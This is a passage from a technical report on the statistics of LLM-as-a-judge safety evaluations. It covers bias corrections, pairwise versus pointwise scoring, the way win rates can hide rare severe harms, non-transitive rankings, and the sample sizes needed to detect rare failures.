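A Rogan–Gladen interval of 76 points gives almost no information about which model is better. The PPI++ result is also less impressive than it looks, because the 41 to 49 votes in each calibration sample would alone give an interval about 23 to 26 points wide by the usual formula. Hundreds of extra verdicts from these judges therefore added little or nothing. This is unsurprising, since the judges' sensitivity and specificity summed to between 1.14 and 1.46, and guessing gives 1.

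Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen correction beats using the human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even for a true rate near 50%. When both are 95%, the correction helps only if the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which is an easier task for the judge.

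Rogan–Gladen's one advantage over plain PPI is that it stays accurate when the labelled sample and the full test contain different shares of unsafe answers, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Safety evaluators often want extra unsafe answers in the labelled sample, because a random sample may contain hardly any. To use PPI, they would have to weight the labels to correct for the extra unsafe answers.

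The same advantage makes it tempting to measure a judge's errors once and apply the correction to every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this can make the estimate worse. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A shared Rogan–Gladen correction put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that ruled out a lead. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap.

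On the maths questions in the same study, the two models were nearly tied, with a true difference of 0.3 points. The judge's J did not differ clearly between them, so a shared correction looked reasonable. The corrected result still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler advises evaluators to publish J for each model, and to weaken their claims when J is low or differs between models.

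An apology could cause this failure in a safety test. Suppose two models both give unsafe answers 10% of the time, but one apologises first, which lowers the judge's sensitivity to its unsafe answers from 90% to 60%. If specificity is 98% for both models, the judge flags 10.8% of the plain model's answers and 7.8% of the apologetic model's. Correcting both rates with the plain model's sensitivity and specificity gives 10% and 6.6%, so the false gap grows from 3.0 points to 3.4.

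### Correcting wins, ties and losses

A pairwise test with ties has three outcomes, so sensitivity and specificity are not enough. Evaluators need a confusion matrix, a table of how often the judge gives each verdict for each true outcome. Here is one for an invented judge that sometimes mistakes the tested model's style for safety:

| True outcome | Judge says win | Judge says tie | Judge says loss |
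|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Tie | 10% | 89.5% | 0.5% |
| Loss | 5% | 35% | 60% |

Suppose the models are evenly matched, with 4% true wins, 4% true losses and 92% true ties. The judge's win rate will be 0.04 × 60% + 0.92 × 10% + 0.04 × 5%, or 11.8%. The same method gives 3.1% losses and 85.1% ties. These rates nearly match the 12 wins, 3 losses and 85 ties that earlier sections treated as evidence of a safer model, yet more than three-quarters of the apparent wins are true ties.

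Lee and colleagues extend their correction to this case. Each of the three observed shares is a weighted sum of the three true shares, so solving the three equations together (multiplying by the inverse of the matrix of weights) recovers the true shares. Here it gives 4% wins, 4% losses and 92% ties. Evaluators have to estimate the matrix, which is difficult because a random sample of 1,000 labelled pairs would contain only about 40 true wins and 40 true losses.

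The next table shows how precisely each method would estimate the net win rate from those 1,000 labels, assuming unlimited judge verdicts. Here, PPI and PPI++ score a win as +1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1.

| Method | Expected net win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | +8.7 points | close to 0 |
| Confusion matrix | 0 | 2.2 points |
| PPI | 0 | 1.2 points |
| Human labels alone | 0 | 0.9 points |
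| PPI++ | 0 | 0.8 points |

The uncorrected result is very precise but wrong. All the corrections remove the bias, but two of them are less precise than using the human labels alone, and PPI++ is only slightly more precise. A better judge would change this order, but with this one, most of the useful information comes from the human labels. Kohli cites a more general 2025 proof that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

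Sood suggests scoring each tie by how often the reference labels favour the tested model when the judge calls a tie, rather than counting it as half a win. The method applies to any verdict or score, but the resulting figures depend on the mix of prompts and models in the labelled sample, so they may not carry over to a new test.

### When unsafe answers are rare

Correction is hardest when nearly every answer is safe, because small errors in specificity then apply to almost the whole test. For example, the judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity might compare two models whose true unsafe rates are 0.1% and 0.5%, a fivefold difference.

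| | True rate 0.1% | True rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the judge reports | 2.09% | 2.44% |
| Corrected with the true specificity, 98% | 0.10% | 0.50% |
| Corrected with a specificity of 98.5% | 0.66% | 1.06% |
| Corrected with a specificity of 97.5% | −0.47% | −0.07% |

Most of the judge's flags are false alarms, so its raw figures make the models look almost equally safe. For the safer model, only about 4% of flagged answers are truly unsafe. The Rogan–Gladen formula recovers both models' true rates if the specificity used is exactly right, but an error of half a percentage point in either direction gives an estimate that is several times too high or below zero.

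Estimating a specificity of 98% to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 answers that people have confirmed as safe. Even that is far too imprecise to distinguish an unsafe-answer rate of 0.1% from one of 0.5%. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that, at a true rate of 0.1%, the Rogan–Gladen correction needs about 25 times as many human labels as a direct human count of a random sample to reach the same precision. Human labellers would also need a false-alarm rate well below 0.5%, which would be hard to achieve given that annotators in the Safe RLHF study disagreed on about a third of safety comparisons.

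Having people check what the judge flags is usually more efficient. Among 10,000 answers with a true unsafe rate of 0.1%, a judge with 90% sensitivity would flag about 209, of which 9 are truly unsafe. Careful reviewers can discard the 200 false alarms, so the judge's specificity no longer matters, but they would still miss the one unsafe answer that the judge passed. If the unsafe answers open with an apology and the sensitivity is really 60%, the judge would pass four, and reviewers won't find them unless they also check a large sample of the answers that the judge called safe.

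## Is it more reliable to compare two answers or to score each one?

An evaluator who distrusts side-by-side verdicts could have the judge score each answer separately and count the higher-scoring one as the winner. This removes position bias, because the judge sees only one answer at a time, but scores have weaknesses too. Studies that tried both methods on the same answers seem to contradict each other. In general, scoring is better at recognising that two answers are equally good, while comparing is better at noticing small differences. None of the studies that checked both methods against human or other reference verdicts used safety data.

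### Evidence for scoring

Irrelevant features of an answer mislead judges more often when they compare two answers than when they score each one. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two MT-Bench answers each of four open Llama and Qwen models preferred. Another model was then told to rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style without changing its content. About 35% of the judges' preferences flipped to the rewritten answer when they compared the answers again, but only about 9% flipped when they scored each answer from 1 to 7. The three styles had almost the same effect, and the two large judges were no more resistant on average than the two small ones.

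A second experiment used prompts with three formatting rules each, which a program could check. Both answers in a pair obeyed every rule and differed only in style. The judges had to say which answer followed the rules better, so a tie was correct. They called a tie on 2% to 7% of pairs when comparing the answers directly, but gave equal scores on 85% to 93% of pairs when scoring each answer separately.

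Giving equally good answers equal scores proves little by itself, since a judge that gave every answer a 7 would do the same. Tripathi and colleagues therefore also paired a fully correct answer with one that broke one, two or three rules. Without style changes, both methods usually identified the correct answer. When the faulty answer was also assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two rules, while scoring accuracy barely changed.

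A judge comparing two answers can also pick different winners when it repeats the comparison. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair went against its own majority verdict. The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan concludes that a judge asked for a winner often names one even when it scores the two answers almost the same.

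This is weaker evidence for scoring than it looks. The answers averaged more than 9 out of 10, which left little room for scores to show a difference. Single scores also had a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so a judge would have to score each answer about 30 times to distinguish a gap of 0.3 points from chance. The judges' preferences were steady on 14 of the 29 pairs, with only 2.9% of verdicts going against the majority. These preferences could reflect real differences or a steady bias, and the study had no human verdicts to show which.

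### Evidence for comparing

A judge can give two answers the same score even when it can detect a difference between them. Landesberg studied best-of-N selection, in which a judge picks the best of several answers to one prompt. The judge, GPT-5, could score answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and it gave both answers the same score in 66.5% of pairs.

Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs directly. In 3,662 of them, GPT-5 had earlier given both answers the same score, but their reference scores in the study differed. In the direct comparison, GPT-5 picked a winner in 97.9% of those pairs, and its accuracy was 78.5%. Accuracy was 66.3% where the gap between reference scores was small and 94.1% where it was large.

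The same data also show a drawback of comparing. The paper's percentages imply about 520 further pairs in which both GPT-5 and the reference gave the two answers equal scores. When GPT-5 compared the answers in these pairs, it can have called at most about 200 ties, so it picked a winner in at least 60% of them.

Comparing answers also did worse than scoring them in a smaller test with four answers per prompt. Landesberg measured how much of the possible improvement over a random choice each method achieved. GPT-4.1-mini achieved 26.2% by scoring and 12.3% by comparing every pair. GPT-5 achieved 79.8% by scoring and 68.6% by comparing, although on only 40 prompts.

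*PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) shows how the errors of the two methods differ. It tests whether judges can tell when an assistant uses its knowledge of a user appropriately. In each pair, one answer does so and the other contains one planted error. Scoring each answer put the correct one ahead in 63.0% of pairs, missed the difference in 35.9% by giving both the same score, and preferred the faulty one in about 1%. If evaluators broke the ties with a coin toss, scoring would be right in about 81% of pairs. Comparing the two answers was right in 89.0%, but it may have preferred the faulty answer in as many as 11%.

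Scores also bunch near the top of the scale. In *Before the Action*, a 2026 test of how well models form hypotheses, 95% to 98% of scores in scientific subjects were at least 4 out of 5. Head-to-head judging still spread the models over 345 to 490 rating points in each subject. A wide spread does not prove that the judging is accurate, because a judge that always preferred longer answers could also produce one. The two methods put roughly 76% to 91% of model pairs in the same order, depending on the subject.

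Comparing may also make results depend less on the choice of judge. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, calculates how reliable a test with one judge could become if it had unlimited prompts:

highest possible reliability = S / (S + D)

S is the variance between models, and D is the variance caused by judges disagreeing about particular models. Using more prompts cannot reduce D. The result was 0.986 for comparisons, compared with 0.60 to 0.79 for scores on four sets of prompts.

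The advantage of comparing answers is less certain with better judges. The scoring figures come from a panel of nine judges that included a deliberately weak model and an outdated one. With only the six current judges, the scoring figures rise to between 0.80 and 0.93. The 95% interval for comparisons starts at 0.93, or at 0.82 in one analysis that leaves out the oldest tested models. High reliability means only that the judges agree, and they can share a bias, such as the preference for apologies.

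### How one mechanism produces both results

Suppose a judge forms an impression of each answer's safety on a 10-point scale, and an apology raises that impression by 0.4 points without making the answer safer. The judge gives whole-number scores when it rates answers one at a time, and picks whichever answer seems safer when it compares two.

| Pair | True safety | Judge's impression | Scores | Comparison |
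|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly safer | A 7.4, B 7.0 | A 7.4, B 7.0 | 7 and 7 (wrong) | A wins (right) |
| Equally safe, but A apologises | A 7.0, B 7.0 | A 7.4, B 7.0 | 7 and 7 (right) | A wins (wrong) |

The judge's impressions are the same in both rows, so it cannot identify which gap is real. Comparing the two answers turns either gap into a full win, while rounding their scores removes both gaps.

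Rounding affects an average over many prompts less than it affects a single choice. If impressions are spread evenly between whole numbers, a gap of 0.4 points changes the rounded score in about 40% of pairs, so the average scores still differ by about 0.4. That average is usually enough for a safety evaluation, but best-of-N selection requires the right choice on every prompt. Averaging doesn't help if nearly every answer gets a 9, and it doesn't remove the false 0.4 points from the apology.

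Finer scores can recover some of the information lost to rounding. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had models rate political texts for qualities such as negativity. Llama 3.3 70B gave most campaign advertisements either 1 or 8 on a 9-point scale. Comparing texts in pairs produced better measurements than plain scores like these. The researchers then weighted each score by the probability the model assigned to it, so a model that gave 60% to 7 and 40% to 8 would produce a score of 7.4.

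These weighted scores generally matched or beat comparisons when the models had five worked examples. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the weighted scores correlated with human rankings at 0.87, 0.92 and 0.66 on the three datasets, against 0.84, 0.87 and 0.56 for comparisons. Weighting helped Llama 3.3 70B less, because that model put almost all its probability on a single number. The results therefore support scoring over comparison only when the scores are fine-grained enough.

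Evaluators cannot get these probabilities from many commercial models, but they can average repeated scores instead. When Landesberg averaged five scores per answer, the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%. Accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so breaking a tie often did not lead to the right answer.

In some tasks, poor use of the scoring scale can explain the whole advantage of comparing answers over scoring each one. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) traces the advantage to where judges placed their scores on the scale, not to how they ordered the papers. The advantage disappeared once the researchers recalibrated the scores.

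### Do the studies conflict?

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of pairs. Tripathi and colleagues built equal pairs, where a tie is correct, while Liu and colleagues built unequal pairs, where a tie is wrong. A method that often declares a tie will therefore look good in the first study and bad in the second.

In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested the same judges on ordinary pairs of answers from MT-Bench and on 319 misleading pairs, in which the worse answer looked polished but failed to follow the instruction. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people.

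| Judge | Ordinary pairs, scoring | Ordinary pairs, comparing | Misleading pairs, scoring | Misleading pairs, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

Comparing two answers was more reliable on every ordinary set of pairs, but scoring each answer separately was more reliable on every misleading set. The researchers used plain, rounded scores for the ordinary pairs and unrounded, probability-weighted scores for the misleading ones. Rounding may therefore partly explain why scoring did worse on the ordinary pairs, but it cannot explain why scoring did better on the misleading ones. Seeing the two answers together seems to have made the judges easier to mislead.

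Jeong and colleagues suggest that direct comparison draws judges' attention to superficial features, as it can with people. They read the judges' explanations for 100 wrong verdicts on misleading pairs. In 64, the judge correctly described the worse answer's weaknesses but chose it anyway.

Seeing both answers can also help. In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) had eight models grade answers in 47 language varieties for qualities such as fluency and tone. In the method they call "pairwise", the judge sees both answers and grades each from 1 to 5 instead of picking a winner. The researchers then work out the winner from the grades. Agreement with human graders rose from 37–45% when judges graded each answer alone to 50–59% when they graded both together. The human graders had also seen both answers, which may have favoured the side-by-side method.

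*MENLO* and the social-science study therefore conflict less than their main findings suggest. Whitehouse and colleagues found that seeing a second answer helps judges use a coarse scale, and Licht and colleagues found that judges need the second answer less when their scores are finer.

The age of the judge models explains some of the remaining disagreement. On misleading pairs, comparing trailed scoring by 16 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo but by only 2 points (six of 319 pairs) with GPT-4o. Tripathi and colleagues used open models from 2024, while Landesberg got the strongest results for comparing from GPT-5. But the large judges in the Tripathi study flipped as often as the small ones, so a more capable judge is not necessarily harder to distract.

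### What this means for safety tests

Before-and-after safety tests contain many pairs of answers that are equally safe or nearly so. Suppose 900 of 1,000 pairs are equally safe, the tested model is safer in 60, and the baseline is safer in 40. The true net win rate is then +2 percentage points.

The next table uses error rates close to those above. When two answers are equally safe, comparing them gives a tie 5% of the time, and scoring each one gives a tie 90% of the time. When one answer is safer, comparing picks it 89% of the time and picks the wrong answer the other 11%. Scoring picks the safer answer 63% of the time, gives a tie 36% of the time and picks the wrong answer 1% of the time. A "false winner" is a winner picked from an equally safe pair.

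| | Comparing | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Net win rate if false winners split evenly | +1.6 points | +1.2 points |
| Standard error | 3.1 points | 1.2 points |
| Net win rate if 60% of false winners favour the tested model | +18.7 points | +3.0 points |

Scoring misses over a third of the 100 real differences, but it gives the more useful result because it produces only 90 false winners, while comparing produces 855. If a feature such as tone makes the tested model the winner in 60% of those 855 cases, a 2-point advantage looks like almost 19 points. The same bias distorts the scoring result much less.

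The error rates come from different judges and subjects, so the table illustrates the risk but does not predict the error rates of any particular safety test. Some safety judges often call ties when comparing answers, as in the SHARD tests, where the judge tied on more than 90% of harmlessness comparisons. Tripathi and colleagues found ties in only 2% to 7% of formatting comparisons. A judge that often calls ties would produce far fewer false winners, but it might miss real differences, as scoring does. Evaluators can check for this by trying both methods on pairs with known verdicts.

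There is little direct evidence about safety. Tripathi and colleagues tested formatting and general chat, Landesberg tested general chat, Yagubyan tested a mix of everyday tasks, Whitehouse and colleagues tested language quality, and Licht and colleagues tested political texts.

One study that did use harmful text suggests that the choice of method matters. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how harmful the output of 23 models was, using an automated harm score and a win rate, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o-mini judged a model's text the more harmful. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.41. Each win rate used a small sample of texts, and sampling noise lowers a correlation, so the methods may agree better than that. We also cannot tell from the correlation which measure is more accurate.

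Scoring can fail badly on harm too. In *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), one judge gave irrelevant answers an average harm score of 4.41 and harmful answers only 4.01. Harmful answers scored higher under another prompt, which told the judge to treat irrelevant answers as refusals and to ignore disclaimers. A judge that misunderstands what counts as harm will make mistakes whether it compares answers or scores them.

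Evaluators can also combine the methods. Jeong and colleagues had judges assess each answer alone in writing before comparing the two. This raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy at comparing misleading pairs from 68.0% to 78.1% but lowered its accuracy on ordinary pairs from 67.2% to 64.1%. GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed on either set. *MENLO* instead lets the judge see both answers side by side while grading each one. This is useful for safety because a tie between two safe answers would look different from a tie between two dangerous ones.

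## Can a model win more often and still do more harm?

A model can win more often and still do more harm, even if the judge always identifies the less harmful answer and calls a tie only when two answers are equally harmful. This is because the win rate counts every comparison once, however large the difference in harm between the answers.

### Three losses against 300 wins

Suppose a tactless remark does 1 unit of harm and usable instructions for poisoning someone do 1,000. Evaluators compare model B with a baseline, model A, on 1,000 prompts.

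| Prompts | Verdict | B's answer compared with A's | Effect on B's total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | B wins | 1 unit milder | −300 |
| 3 | B loses | 1,000 units worse | +3,000 |
| 697 | Tie | Equally harmful | 0 |
| **1,000** | | | **+2,700** |

B does 2,700 units more harm than A, even though its decisive win rate is 99.0%, its half-tie win rate is 64.9%, its net win rate is +29.7 points and its win-or-tie rate is 99.7%. A sign test would rule out chance, and B would easily pass a non-inferiority test on its net win rate.

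Data that record only which answer is better are called ordinal, while cardinal data also record by how much. If w and l are the win and loss rates, the change in average harm is:

change in average harm = l × (average size of a loss) − w × (average size of a win)

Win and loss counts supply w and l but neither of the sizes. B is more harmful than A whenever its average loss is more than w/l times as large as its average win:

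| Decisive win rate | Wins per loss | B is more harmful if its average loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (12 wins, 3 losses) | 4 | 4 average wins |
| 95% | 19 | 19 average wins |
| 99.0% (300 wins, 3 losses) | 100 | 100 average wins |

A model is certain to have done less harm on the tested prompts only if it wins some comparisons and loses none. Even then, it could fail badly on a prompt outside the test.

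A model can also lose more comparisons than it wins and still do less harm overall. In the SHARD tests, the revised answers from Mistral 7B lost about 18 harmlessness comparisons for every one they won. They would still have reduced total harm if the average win prevented more than about 18 times as much harm as the average loss added.

The units in the example are invented, and people disagree about how many tactless remarks equal one poisoning. But anyone who reads a win rate as a measure of harm is making that judgement too, because they treat every difference between responses as the same size.

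### Why a better formula cannot recover the sizes

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that no number of comparisons can make up for the missing information. They show that no training method that chooses among possible models using only ordinal comparisons can always choose the one its developer would prefer.

The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Model A gives the better answer to the first prompt, and model B gives the better answer to the second. Two developers agree on both verdicts, but one cares more about the first prompt and prefers A overall, while the other cares more about the second and prefers B. Their comparison data are identical, so any method that uses only those data must choose the same model for both developers, and that choice will be wrong for one of them.

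The same argument applies when an evaluator uses a win rate to choose between two models. In the paper's example, one model corrects a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100 units, and the other improves the style of two answers by 0.2 units each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons.

The theorem shows that such mistakes are possible, but not how often they happen. One of the paper's experiments gives a rough idea. Labellers compared pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for them to say which model they preferred overall. A training method that used only their verdicts on single answers favoured the model they preferred in 83.3% of 401 cases. A method that used how much they would pay for each improvement did so in 90.3%. The same people supplied the prices and the overall preferences, so the result shows that their prices matched their own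 priorities, but it doesn't show whether those priorities were sensible.

In a larger experiment, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on choices and another on prices. On prompts held back from training, the two models produced the preferred answer almost equally often, 51.1% and 51.6% of the time. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet weighted the cases by importance, the figures became 46.0% and 49.0%. The nearly equal unweighted rates hid a trade-off. The model trained on choices did better where the answers differed in style, and the one trained on prices did better where they differed in substance.

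### Can a judge's uncertainty reveal the sizes?

The theorem assumes that each comparison records only which answer is better. Real judges are inconsistent, and usually more so when two answers are close. If people prefer one answer 55% of the time in one pair and 95% of the time in another, the difference between the answers is probably larger in the second pair. The Bradley–Terry formula makes this relationship exact, so under that formula win rates do give some information about the size of the difference.

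Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much. They assume that each user gives every option a utility, or value, between 0 and 1. A user with utilities u(x) and u(y) then prefers x to y with this probability:

P(prefers x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

The number β (beta) sets how sharply choices respond to a difference in utility. The researchers allow unlimited comparisons in total, but each user may provide only one, so nobody can work out an individual user's utilities. They then ask how far a method that sees only the comparisons can fall short of the best option. Distortion is the highest possible average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. A perfect method would have a distortion of 1, but with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee less than:

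D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

The mathematics behind this limit also bounds harm in a test of two models when harm is scored from 0 to 1 and prompts take the place of users. If the judge prefers B at least half the time, B's average harm is at most D times A's.

| β | Correct verdicts when harm differs by 0.1 | Correct verdicts when harm differs by 1 | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 73.1% | 1.08 |
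| 5 | 62.2% | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 73.1% | 99.995% | 5.00 |
| 50 | 99.3% | almost 100% | 25.0 |

The guarantee gets weaker as the judge gets better, because win rates reflect the size of a difference in harm only through the judge's mistakes. Once a verdict is nearly certain, a larger difference barely changes it. Suppose β is 10, and B gives the most harmful answer possible on 1% of prompts, where A's answer is harmless. On the other 99%, B's answer is harmless and A's has a harm of 0.002. Each model wins about half the comparisons, but B's average harm is five times A's.

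Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) state the general result in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Groups of people with different average utilities can produce the same win probability, even for one prompt with two answers, unless the probability of preferring an answer rises linearly with the difference in utility between the answers.

In the 300/3 example, the guarantee is too weak to help anyone decide whether to release B. If 1,000 units of harm count as 1 on the new scale, one unit is 0.001. A judge that is right 99% of the time about one-unit differences then has a β of about 4,600, which makes D about 2,300. The guarantee is therefore only that B's average harm is at most about 2,300 times A's.

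A much noisier judge, with a β of 5, would be right on only 50.1% of the pairs that differ by one unit, but on 99.3% of those that differ by 1,000. If it guessed at random on equal pairs, B's expected win rate would be 49.9%, which correctly ranks B behind. But evaluators would need roughly 800,000 verdicts to distinguish that rate from 50%.

More basically, how often judges prefer one answer may reflect how obvious the difference is rather than how serious it is. Whitfill and Slocum consider one answer with an obvious spelling error and another with dangerous medical advice. People would choose a better alternative to either one nearly 100% of the time, so the Bradley–Terry formula would treat the two improvements as equally large. Conversely, a judge can split its verdicts evenly over a lethal error that it cannot recognise. Most datasets also have only one verdict per pair, so this frequency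 cannot be measured.

Ranking many models can lose more information. Gölz and colleagues show that a Bradley–Terry leaderboard orders models by their overall win rates. They also show that when β is large, its worst-case distortion is at least about β, which is twice the best possible. The distortion is at most D² if the two models in each comparison are drawn independently, but it may have no limit if they are not, as when a site deliberately pairs its top models more often. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) gives a limit of 2D for another method, which ranks each option by how many rivals it beats.

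### Three models that beat each other in a circle

Win rates can also fail to rank models. Suppose each of three models has three possible safety scores for its answers, all equally likely, and higher scores are safer.

| Model | Possible safety scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4 or 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6 or 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5 or 7 | 5 |

A wins five of the nine equally likely pairings of its scores with B's, because its 9 beats all three of B's scores and its 4 and 2 each beat only the 1. B also beats C in five of nine pairings, as does C against A. Mathematicians call dice with this property non-transitive.

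If evaluators compare each model only with a fixed baseline, the baseline decides the ranking:

| Baseline | Win rates against it | Apparent order, safest first |
|---|---|---|
| A | C 55.6%, B 44.4% | C, A, B |
| B | A 55.6%, C 44.4% | A, B, C |
| C | B 55.6%, A 44.4% | B, C, A |

Each model ranks first against one baseline and last against another. A developer who compared each new version only with the previous one could replace A with C, C with B, and B with A. Each change would look like an improvement, but the third would bring back the original model.

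These win rates also don't measure how far apart the scores are. If B's lowest score fell from 1 to −1,000, every verdict would stay the same, but B's average would fall from 5 to about −329.

Because the judge in this example ranks each set of three answers consistently, it can award at most two of the three wins in the cycle on any one set. The three win rates can therefore average at most two-thirds, though one of them can be much higher. *Long Run Non‐Transitivity of Win Ratio and How to Rule It Out* likewise finds that in clinical trials that compare patients in pairs, even very high win probabilities can be part of a cycle.

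### How much the baseline matters in practice

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) looked for cycles among 20 models on AlpacaEval. In four groups of three models, GPT-4-Turbo as the judge gave inconsistent verdicts on 4.0% to 8.5% of prompts, most often when all three models were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21% to 23% of prompts. Allowing the judge to call ties made inconsistency more common.

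These inconsistencies mostly disappeared in the averages. When GPT-4-Turbo judged every pair in both orders, no three models formed a cycle in their overall win rates. But the rankings depended on the baseline. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of models had the same position in any two rankings. Some of these changes were probably swaps between models with almost equal win rates.

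A baseline can also distort a ranking even without cycles. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) compared every pair among 22 models on 750 prompts, using five judges and about 866,000 comparisons. It then checked how well each model would have worked as the only baseline. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, using the best baseline changed the order of about 5 of the 231 pairs of models relative to the full set of comparisons. Using the worst, OpenAI's o3, changed about 21. The choice of baseline mattered about as much as the choice of judge.

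The strongest and weakest models made the worst baselines. The judge preferred o3 to every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so with o3 as the baseline, those prompts were no help in comparing the other models with one another. A safety test could have the same problem if its baseline refuses almost everything, because most models would tie with it or lose to it on most prompts, even if some of their losses were trivial and others disastrous.

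*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) gives reasons to worry less about inconsistent judges. Six language models compared school texts for readability and student essays for quality. No judge produced a true cycle in the sampled groups of three texts. In most inconsistencies, the judge could not separate text A from B or B from C but did separate A from C, which is reasonable if two small differences add up to a noticeable one.

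Brocai and Becker also found that inconsistency on close pairs had little effect on a ranking. A judge's consistency on the quarter of pairs with the widest gaps had a correlation of 0.90 with how well its ranking matched the human one. For the closest quarter, the correlation was only 0.25 and could easily have been due to chance. An overall agreement rate has the same weakness as a win rate, since it counts a mistake about a tiny difference as much as a mistake about a huge one.

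But these rankings compared single texts on one quality. Even when a judge is consistent on each prompt, averaging over many prompts can produce cycles between models, so finding no cycles between texts doesn't rule them out between models.

### When a win rate is a fair summary

Zhang and Ranganath (2025) give the strongest defence of win rates in *Preference learning made easy*. They set two requirements for any measure based on comparisons. With a single prompt and one fixed answer per model, a model's score should rise with the probability that its answer is preferred. With many prompts and possible answers, each should count in proportion to how often it occurs. They prove that only a win rate, or an average of preference probabilities rescaled without changing their order, meets both requirements. They also prove that if the Bradley–Terry formula holds, the same model is best against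 every baseline.

An evaluator who has only comparisons therefore has good reason to report a win rate. But the second requirement weights prompts by how common they are, not by how much harm they could do, so a disaster on three prompts in 1,000 gets a weight of 0.3%. Adjusting that weight for severity requires information that the comparisons don't contain.

A win rate against a fixed baseline on fixed prompts fairly describes which model is safer more often. Cycles don't affect that claim because it concerns only two models. Evaluators running a before-and-after test also don't need to look for a neutral baseline.

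A win rate can also show which model does less harm in total if the differences in harm are similar in size. Suppose that, leaving out ties, the largest difference in a test is at most k times the smallest. A model that wins more than k comparisons for each one it loses must then have done less total harm on those prompts. A model with 12 wins and 3 losses meets this condition if k is below 4, which may be realistic in a test made up entirely of mild insults. In the 300/3 example, k would have to be below 100, but it is 1,000.

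## How many comparisons would reveal a rare severe failure?

Suppose model A gives a severely harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 and model B never does. On every other prompt the two are equally safe, and the judge correctly calls a tie. B then wins 0.1% of comparisons, loses none and ties the rest. Its net win rate is +0.1 points and its half-tie win rate is 50.05%, so the models look evenly matched.

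### From 6,000 prompts to 770,000

A two-sided sign test needs at least six decisive comparisons, all in B's favour, to find a significant difference at the usual 5% level. If the models were equally safe, the probability that six verdicts would all favour the same model is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3.1%. With five verdicts, it is 6.3%. At one failure per 1,000 prompts, evaluators need 6,000 prompts to expect six failures.

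They could still be unlucky. If λ (lambda) is the expected number of failures, the Poisson formula gives the probability of seeing exactly k of them:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

The first two rows of this table use the sizes of the SHARD test sets.

| Prompts | Chance of seeing no failure | Chance of six or more |
|---|---|---|
| 939 | 39% | under 0.1% |
| 3,267 | 4% | 11% |
| 6,000 | 0.2% | 55% |
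| 7,900 | under 0.1% | 80% |

These figures assume a judge that never picks a winner between equally safe answers. Suppose it picks one at random in 20% of ties. The expected net win rate is still +0.1 points, but about 20% of comparisons are now decisive, so the standard error is √(0.2008/N). For the net win rate to stand 1.96 standard errors from zero, N must be:

N = 0.2008 × (1.96 / 0.001)² ≈ 770,000

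Even a test of that size has only about a 50% chance of a significant result, and reaching an 80% chance takes about 1.6 million prompts. Although the judge in this example favours neither model, its random verdicts on harmless pairs are enough to hide the failures.

Evaluators who read the losing answers need far fewer prompts, because one set of usable instructions for a serious crime shows that A can fail. With 3,000 prompts, there is a 95% chance that A fails at least once. But if the judge breaks 20% of ties, evaluators would have to read about 600 decisive pairs to find the three expected failures.

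### When no failure appears

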